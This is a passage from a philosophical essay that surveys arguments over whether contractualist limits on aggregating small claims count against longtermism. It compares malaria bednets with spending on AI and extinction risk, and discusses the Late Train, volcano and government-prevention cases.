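| Cut extinction risk by one in 10,000 | 0.01 percentage points | One sixtieth |
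| Cut extinction risk by one percentage point | 1 percentage point | About 1.7 times |

The one-in-10,000 cut would protect about eight billion people and so save 800,000 lives in expectation, but this total is irrelevant on the ex ante view without aggregation, which favors the bednet. The one-percentage-point cut is better than the bednet even without aggregation.

Fischer and the co-author may mean a smaller reduction in risk than the one in the middle row. A basis point is normally a hundredth of a percentage point, but they speak of "multiplying through", as if we removed one ten-thousandth of whatever risk there is. A one-in-30 risk would then fall by only one in 300,000, and the bednet would do up to 1,800 times as much for its recipient.

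If the risk of AI catastrophe is 5%, Greaves and MacAskill's guess implies that $1 billion would lower it by 0.05 percentage points, a twelfth of the bednet figure. Matching that figure would require cutting the risk by 12%, from 5% to 4.4%. Someone who has raised their estimate of near-term AI risk since 2023 would need a smaller proportional cut, but hardly anyone could expect to achieve it with a personal donation.

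### One large budget or a thousand small donations

Michael pointed out that the comparison also depends on how much money we consider at once. Suppose that $100,000 spent on malaria can almost eliminate a 1% risk of death for some especially vulnerable person. The same sum spent on catastrophic risk would pay at most about two people for a year, which surely wouldn't lower anyone's risk of death by a percentage point. This is also true of each additional $100,000.

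The result may change if we treat $100 million as a single decision. That is roughly what the foundation Open Philanthropy was giving each year to charities that GiveWell recommends. Spent on malaria, it would reach many more people than $100,000 would, but on these assumptions it still wouldn't lower anyone's risk by more than one percentage point. Michael thought many people concerned about AI would expect $100 million, or that much each year for several years, to lower the risk of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. If they're right, we should give the money to malaria charities if we make a thousand separate decisions to donate $100,000, but spend it all on reducing the risk from AI if we make one decision about the whole sum.

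Those people would have to be very optimistic, since a one-point cut for $100 million is about 200 times as much per dollar as Greaves and MacAskill's guess implies, even with a 5% risk. Michael also gave a reason to doubt that AI would win at this scale. Some places have around 300 malaria cases a year for every 1,000 people. If half of all infections killed people with a weak immune system, protecting them might lower their risk by 15 percentage points, which AI work could hardly match. (Michael called this estimate naive, partly because such people would probably take extra care.)

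Fischer agreed that these were the probabilities that mattered, but was pessimistic about our ability to reduce AI risk. Fischer added that work on existential risk might sometimes increase it, so even mild risk aversion would favour the Against Malaria Foundation. This reply doesn't address the problem of dividing a budget. A foundation and many small donors may spend the same total with the same effects, and it would be odd if they ought to spend it differently.

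The size of a harm matters as well as its probability. Fischer and a co-author accept that halving someone's 0.02% risk of 50 years of torture could matter more than halving someone else's 20% risk of death. But they think AI is very unlikely to inflict such suffering. They also think contractualists may ignore a sufficiently small probability, because citing it to a child with malaria as an excuse for not helping would sound strained.

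Michael raised the possibility that technology will let people alive today live for thousands of years, which would give each of them far more to lose from extinction. But he noted that a child saved by a bednet might live that long too. The prospect of long life therefore favours existential risk work only if people at risk of malaria are less likely than others to live that long.

### Would a contractualist buy bednets?

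A reduction of 0.6 percentage points is small, and several commenters doubted that contractualism supports AMF at all. One imagined Mary, who will die painfully of a rare disease unless we spend $1 billion on a cure. That is about $3 for each American, and $3 is also close to the price of a bednet. Ex ante contractualism seems to prefer curing Mary to buying some 330 million nets, because no recipient's claim comes near hers. If each net had an independent 0.3% chance of preventing a death, another commenter calculated, we could be more than 99% sure that the nets would save at least 988,000 lives. (The first commenter noted that the real average is a lot lower.)

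Fischer answered that people have weaker claims to large amounts of our resources than to small ones. He also asked only which of the options philanthropists already take seriously contractualism favours, and curing Mary is not one of those options. He conceded that effective altruists might have the wrong priorities even within global health, because they had never aimed to satisfy the strongest individual claims.

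Fischer's other answer is a bigger problem for the post. Michael had suggested that claims against death might be relevant to one another whatever the probabilities, so that many small chances of survival could together outweigh Mary's certain death. Fischer said he would have suggested the same. But this is close to Francis's position, and it makes the small chances offered by existential risk work relevant too. It also reverses the verdict about Amy. If a 0.3% chance of survival is relevant to Mary's certain death, a 1% chance is surely relevant to Amy's 50% risk, and the 200 people's claims then outweigh hers by two expected deaths to half a death. Fischer would need a threshold low enough to include bednets but high enough to exclude existential risk work, and the post gives no reason for one.

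Bednets do better on the ex post view, which the post rejects in favour of the ex ante one. Malaria deaths are largely independent, so we can be nearly certain that enough nets will save many people, and their claims are close to full strength. A contractualist who wants to recommend AMF over both Mary and AI research would do better to follow Scanlon, who holds the ex post view. This doesn't help longtermism, though, because on the ex ante view Mary's claim also outweighs every claim to a slightly lower risk of extinction.

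### Is the ex ante view worth keeping?

A commenter named Jakob thought that we should not care much what the ex ante view implies. He was very probably Jakob Lohmar, who was writing an Oxford dissertation on longtermism and non-consequentialist ethics (described in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Longtermism about the Moral Goodness of Acts*, 2022). Jakob agreed that the view counts against existential risk work, but suspected it also implies that we should give to needy people we know or to small communities rather than to the global poor. This could hold even if we helped each of them a hundred times less than we could help one of the global poor, because we would have a much higher chance of reaching that particular person.

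Jakob called the view "clearly false" because it favours one identified person over any number of statistical lives, and said he knew of nobody who accepts this. (Steuwer comes close.) He thought the ex post view was not much better. He also thought that more plausible ways of limiting aggregation under risk allow work on existential risk, and mentioned Francis's then unpublished paper as reaching similar results. In his view, even a small chance of a much better life gives someone a stronger claim than a mild headache or a few missed minutes of football would.

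Fischer agreed that the statistical lives problem is a serious objection to the ex ante view, but he kept the view as one of several imperfect theories and preferred to look for actions that most of them support. He said that every moral theory has horrible implications, and that people who insist on perfect consistency end up endorsing conclusions they should find horrifying. The ex ante view reflects the compelling idea that we should protect those we know to be most vulnerable. Since Curran had covered the ex post view, her piece and his together showed that contractualists reach much the same practical result on either view.

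That agreement means less if there is a good third view, as Jakob and Francis claim. But Fischer draws only a modest practical conclusion, that anyone who gives some credence to views of this kind should probably not put all their resources into reducing existential risk. Even this depends on how we handle moral uncertainty. Dividing the money in proportion to our credence in each theory would give AMF a share, but if we weigh theories by how much is at stake according to each, the stakes of extinction are so large that all the money might still go to reducing existential risk.

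Other commenters found that the ex ante view gives unstable advice. A lottery to choose one person to sacrifice for everyone's benefit could be in each person's interest beforehand, but once we know who has lost, the view no longer permits the sacrifice. Frick responds by requiring that every step of a procedure be justifiable when we take it. Jakob objected that this gives up the view's most attractive feature, its support for policies that improve everyone's prospects.

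Research raises a similar problem. Suppose we are sure to help A, but could first investigate whether to help B or C instead, which would give each of the three a one-in-three chance. A would lose about 67 percentage points while B and C would gain only 33 each, so we should not investigate. Yet we may add B first, which leaves A and B with 50% each, and then add C, who gains 33 points while A and B lose only 17 each. Whether we may do the research depends on the order in which we consider the candidates.

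### Climate change and the rest of morality

One commenter noted that contractualism covers only what we owe to each other. It leaves out the interests of animals and seems to disregard overall value, so it may not tell us what we ought to do all things considered. Fischer suggested that a contractualist could say either that what we owe to each other is the whole of morality, or that it already takes other moral considerations into account and therefore overrides them. The second option weakens the case for AMF, because the value of humanity's survival may then help determine what we owe.

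A commenter named Eli asked what would happen to problems such as climate change and war between great powers, where one individual's contribution makes little difference to anyone. Fischer replied that we may not owe it to anybody to work on them while others have more pressing needs that we have a good chance of meeting. Eli found this bizarre, because if everyone thought this way, climate scientists would leave their field to earn money for AMF. Another commenter pointed out that AMF would soon run out of people who need nets, but thought that contractualists would then spend almost unlimited resources on helping single identifiable victims.

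Eli also brought up an example from Derek Parfit. A camper leaves broken glass in the woods, and 20 years later a child steps on it. Each person's chance of being hurt is tiny, so it might seem that nobody has a strong claim that the camper should bury the glass. Fischer said that a contractualist can still call the camper callous. But Fischer accepted that the child could not reasonably object to the risk if burying the glass meant neglecting a weighty interest of someone alive now.

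## Does the conflict count against longtermism or against limits on aggregation?

Curran ends the 2025 article with three possible conclusions. Readers who are sure that many weak claims cannot outweigh a strong one may give up longtermism. Readers who are sure that we should protect the far future may take the conflict as further evidence for full aggregation. Curran is drawn to both convictions, and so raises the possibility that no consistent moral theory lets us both save the man in Late Train and attend to catastrophic risks.

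### What giving up longtermism would involve

Heikkinen also noticed the conflict in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* (2022), which describes two donors with $1 million each. Heikkinen wrote the paper in spring 2021, and it appeared three months before Curran's working paper.

Lisa must spend her money on medical treatment in the United States. She can save one person's life now, or set up a foundation that will treat the minor ailments of at least a million people over hundreds of years. Lisa knows the foundation will work, so her choice is like Late Train but spans centuries. Curran's main argument doesn't cover this choice, because it relies on our poor control over distant events.

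Curran's chapter on contractualism, *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, makes a similar point about speeding up human progress. Research, health and literacy programmes might quite reliably bring progress forward by, say, five years, but each future person would gain only a little. Curran's exemption for projects that reliably help the far future therefore covers only those whose benefit to each person is large as well as likely.

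Heikkinen's other donor, Sarah, can give cash to about a thousand very poor households or fund AI research that has a tiny chance of greatly helping a vast number of future people. This is close to Arthur's choice, but Heikkinen judges it only on the ex ante view and does not discuss whether people share a risk. Because Heikkinen also follows Frick in giving separate weight to overall wellbeing, Heikkinen has to stipulate that the research is not overwhelmingly better in expectation, which Curran's argument does not require. Longtermists think such research is often overwhelmingly better, so Sarah's case does not cover the choices they care about most.

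Heikkinen extends the argument to extinction, whereas Curran's chapter assumes that the size of the future population is fixed. Heikkinen suggests that coming into existence may benefit a person, but less than escaping extreme poverty does. Preventing extinction would then combine the weaknesses of both donors' projects, since it offers a tiny chance of many moderate benefits. Heikkinen concludes that longtermists cannot accommodate limits on aggregation without abandoning work to prevent extinction, and should argue against the limits instead.

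Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, starts from John Taurek and Weyma Lübbe's stricter view that numbers never count in themselves. On this view, if five people each need a fifth of our supply of a drug and David needs all of it, we should toss a coin. It still allows us to favour people who have more to gain or who are worse off.

Moreno thinks low probabilities make this count against longtermism, although it at first seems to support it. So many people may live in the future that the person with the most to gain, and the worst-off person of all, will probably be among them. Like Curran, Moreno contrasts shared risks with independent ones. If 1,000 people are on a ship that may sink, lowering each person's risk of death by one in a thousand gives us a 0.1% chance of saving anyone. If they instead faced independent risks from a disease, the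 same reduction would give us a chance of about 63%. Moreno thinks extinction and AI disasters are more like the shared risk on the ship.

Moreno nevertheless recommends focusing on the near to medium term rather than on the present, because the people of the next few centuries may far outnumber us and we may have a reasonable chance of helping them. Moreno cites Heikkinen, so the two papers are not entirely independent. Anyone who thinks we should simply save the five rather than David will not accept Moreno's starting point.

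Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, lists Curran's and Heikkinen's papers among the ways to resist the case for reducing existential risk. Thorstad warns that it is difficult to resist the case in these ways while accepting longtermists' figures. Greaves and MacAskill, for example, estimate that early work on detecting asteroids cost 14 cents per expected life saved. The warning applies to Heikkinen, whose theory allows a large enough total of small claims to outweigh a large one, but not to Curran, who holds that irrelevant claims stay irrelevant however many there are.

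Thorstad himself disputes the figures. In the most favourable version of one well-known model, a $250 billion biosecurity programme costs at most $5 per year of life saved. But the model ignores other dangers that could still wipe out the people the programme protects. Thorstad calculates that if the total risk of extinction is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200, while the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. If similar corrections apply widely, full aggregation will favour longtermist projects less often, which leaves less of a conflict to resolve.

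### Do we really put lives before conveniences?

A longtermist who takes Heikkinen's advice has to explain away the verdict about the train. Joe Horton argues that partial aggregation cannot consistently rank deaths above trivial harms once we add risk. Francis illustrates the objection with a variant of Fair Lottery in which we can either save one Californian, who will be picked at random from the whole state, or spare everyone in Texas a migraine. As with the broken fingers, both the ex ante view and Francis's own theory imply that we should prevent the migraines if there are enough of them.

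Horton finds it bizarre to save a known person's life rather than prevent any number of migraines, but to prevent the migraines rather than save the life of someone we cannot yet identify. Horton adds that anyone who does this has failed to capture the conviction behind partial aggregation, which is that we should prevent deaths rather than any number of trivial harms.

Francis replies that someone who will certainly die without our help has a powerful complaint if we abandon them, whereas none of the Californians has such a complaint before the draw. Francis again supports this with the Individualist Restriction.

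Francis also tests our intuitions with the example of in-flight entertainment. Air pollution killed roughly 3.3 million people in 2015, and making screens for aeroplanes accounts for between 0.003% and 0.01% of the world economy. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making them causes about 100 to 330 deaths a year. Few people think it obvious that we must stop making them. Francis thinks the case for stopping would be much stronger if the factories instead leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy.

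However, the two versions differ in more than whether we know the victims. We can easily trace a death from the leak to the factory, but nobody can trace a particular death from air pollution to a screen. A fairer comparison would use a leak that each year kills several people with an allergy no test can detect. Many people would probably want to close that factory too, which would favour Horton.

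Alastair Norcross had used an example like the screens to argue that we do not really believe trivial harms can never outweigh a death. Speed limits raise the same question, since a lower limit would save some lives but make many journeys slightly longer. But most of the people at risk on the roads also benefit from faster travel. We can justify the current limit to each of them on the grounds that the benefit to them is worth the risk, without adding up different people's claims. We cannot offer the man on the track the same justification for sparing the train's passengers a delay.

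Everyday trade-offs therefore give only modest support to full aggregation. Francis's theory implies that we should stop the train and that Arthur should fund the AI research, so if it survives Horton's objection, it also answers Curran's pessimism about finding a theory that satisfies both convictions.

### Do high stakes settle what we ought to do?

Greaves and MacAskill argue more directly from the value of the far future to a duty to protect it, in what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument. They claim that if one option would do vastly more good than the others, violates no serious moral constraint, and requires comparatively little personal sacrifice, we ought to choose that option or one nearly as good. If our choices about the far future fit this description, we ought to do roughly what is best for the far future.

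The Effective Altruism Forum post *in defense of stakes sensitivity* calls the principle extremely modest. Moderate deontologists, who think it is usually wrong to break certain moral rules even for a good cause, already allow exceptions when enough is at stake. The principle is weaker than that, since it applies only to acts that break no serious moral rule.

Late Train shows that the principle is less modest than it looks. A bystander who leaves the lever alone fails to rescue the man but does not kill him, so no constraint against killing applies. The bystander sacrifices nothing either way. With enough passengers, the total harm of the delays can be as large as we like, so the principle requires the bystander to let the man die. Heikkinen makes the same objection with a choice between saving one life and preventing every broken nail in the history of the universe.

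Heikkinen also explains why the principle seems plausible at first. The usual examples are lying to a murderer to save ten people, or killing one person to save thousands. In both, each person we would save has at least as much to lose as the person we would wrong. Longtermists could restrict the principle to stakes made up of relevant claims, but they would then have to show that tiny chances of benefit are relevant, which Curran denies.

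Greaves and MacAskill anticipated resistance from opponents of aggregation. The 2019 version of their paper discusses deciding whether to fight in wartime Britain, voting, joining an important protest and cutting one's carbon emissions. Each action brings only a tiny expected benefit to any other individual, yet some of these actions are clearly obligatory. Heikkinen replies that small benefits can matter when nothing weightier competes with them, so we may have a duty to vote, but not if voting means leaving someone to die.

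This deals with the voter but not the soldier, who may lose his life to give many others a tiny benefit each. To explain his duty, an opponent of aggregation would need to appeal to something else, such as fairness or the obligations of citizenship. Heikkinen suggests something similar for voting. It is not obvious that we have such obligations to people thousands of years away.

According to Moreno, they argue in the 2021 version that any plausible theory must explain why special norms apply when a huge amount is at stake, such as when a natural disaster threatens millions of people. They think any explanation available to opponents of aggregation will also support longtermism.

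As a fallback, the forum post argues that we can have decisive reason to do what is best even if we do not call it a duty. That would help against the view that longtermist projects are admirable but optional, but Curran and Heikkinen hold that these projects can be impermissible when people with stronger claims need the money.

### Volcanoes, pandemics and the ten patients

Arthur's choice involves only living people, so Curran's argument also counts against protecting the living from disasters. Curran imagines a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing all 10 million residents of a city. An engineering project would remove the risk and save 5,000 lives in expectation. The same money would cure one patient, Donald, who will otherwise die. Without aggregation, we must cure Donald on both the ex ante and ex post views. The same objection would apply to preparing for a rare pandemic. Curran admits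 that this is "a hard bullet" to bite, since governments seem obliged to prepare for disasters even when this leaves the sick somewhat worse off.

Curran's chapter offers two replies, both using the ex post view. One is to judge whole programmes instead of single projects. A government that protects many places from natural disasters can expect to save lives somewhere, even if it can't expect any particular project to do so. If 6,000 cities each faced an independent 0.05% risk, protecting them all would give a 95% chance of saving at least one. Projects like Arthur's each have an independent five-in-ten-million chance of success, so a programme would need about six million of them to have the same chance of at least one success, a scale Curran thinks is impractical.

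Curran acknowledges that this reply has weaknesses. A programme with a 70% chance of saving lives seems well worth having, but without aggregation a claim discounted by 30% is still outweighed by Donald's. Partial aggregation does better here, because the discounted claims are strong enough to count. A useless project could also gain approval by being added to a programme that is justified without it.

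Curran's other reply distinguishes two reasons why the chance of saving anyone can be low. Earthquake-resistant buildings and evacuation plans work well, and their chance of saving lives is low only because disasters are rare. Over a longer period, a disaster becomes more likely, and so does the benefit. But we do not know whether efforts to help the far future will work at all, and a longer period does not make them more likely to work.

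This difference is real, but it isn't enough for Curran's purposes. Suppose the 0.05% is an annual risk and the engineering works last a century. The chance that they will ever be needed is just under 5%, so Donald's claim remains far stronger than any resident's. The reply may also permit some longtermist projects. If we could reliably deflect asteroids, a permanent defence against them would, like the volcano defences, be unlikely to save anyone soon only because the disaster is rare.

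Moreno suggests another way for opponents of aggregation to support disaster relief. People who do not yet know where disaster will strike can all accept a policy of saving the larger number, because it gives each of them the best chance of survival. The same reasoning applies to Arthur's choice if the ten patients come from the threatened country. Before anyone falls ill, each citizen has a one-in-ten-million chance of being among the ten, while the research would lower each citizen's risk of death by five in ten million. A policy of funding the research would therefore give every citizen a better chance of survival.

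Moreno points out that this reasoning does not extend to future generations. People alive today already know that they would lose under a policy that favours the far future, so they have no self-interested reason to agree to it. An opponent of aggregation can therefore support preparing for disasters and reject longtermism, provided that a prior agreement of this kind is still binding once Donald is ill.

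Someone who doubts that proviso may well treat the volcano case as a reductio. Most people are probably about as sure that a government may protect the city as that the bystander must stop the train. But the volcano case does not show that we should aggregate without limit, because partial aggregation can also permit protecting the city if Francis is right that small risks of death are relevant.

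### Can governments justify prevention without aggregation?

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, defend spending on nuclear, pandemic and AI risks without relying on longtermism. They propose measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that these would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so each American's risk of death would fall by at least 0.055 percentage points. That is about 1,100 times the reduction Arthur can offer each citizen.

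Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives in expectation. American government agencies value saved lives by estimating how much people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At $7 million per expected life saved, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

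The calculation adds up small reductions in a shared risk, a kind of sum that Curran's argument rules out when someone with a much stronger claim needs the money. But Shulman and Thornley also appeal to people's own interests, and that appeal may not depend on aggregation. If Americans split the cost equally, each would pay about $1,200 for a benefit worth nearly $2,000 on average. If each person gained more than they paid, nobody would have a complaint against the spending. Curran's argument does not count against such reasons of self-interest.

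In practice taxes are unequal, and some people would pay more for safety than others. A government might also take the money from hospitals that would otherwise save patients like Donald. It would then have to weigh a certain death against small risks to millions of people, and Donald would still have a complaint even though most taxpayers get a good bargain.

Shulman and Thornley believe a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. If so, longtermists could get most of what they want from governments without winning the argument about aggregation. The exceptions are projects that do little for people alive today, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund these only as far as present citizens are willing to pay for them.
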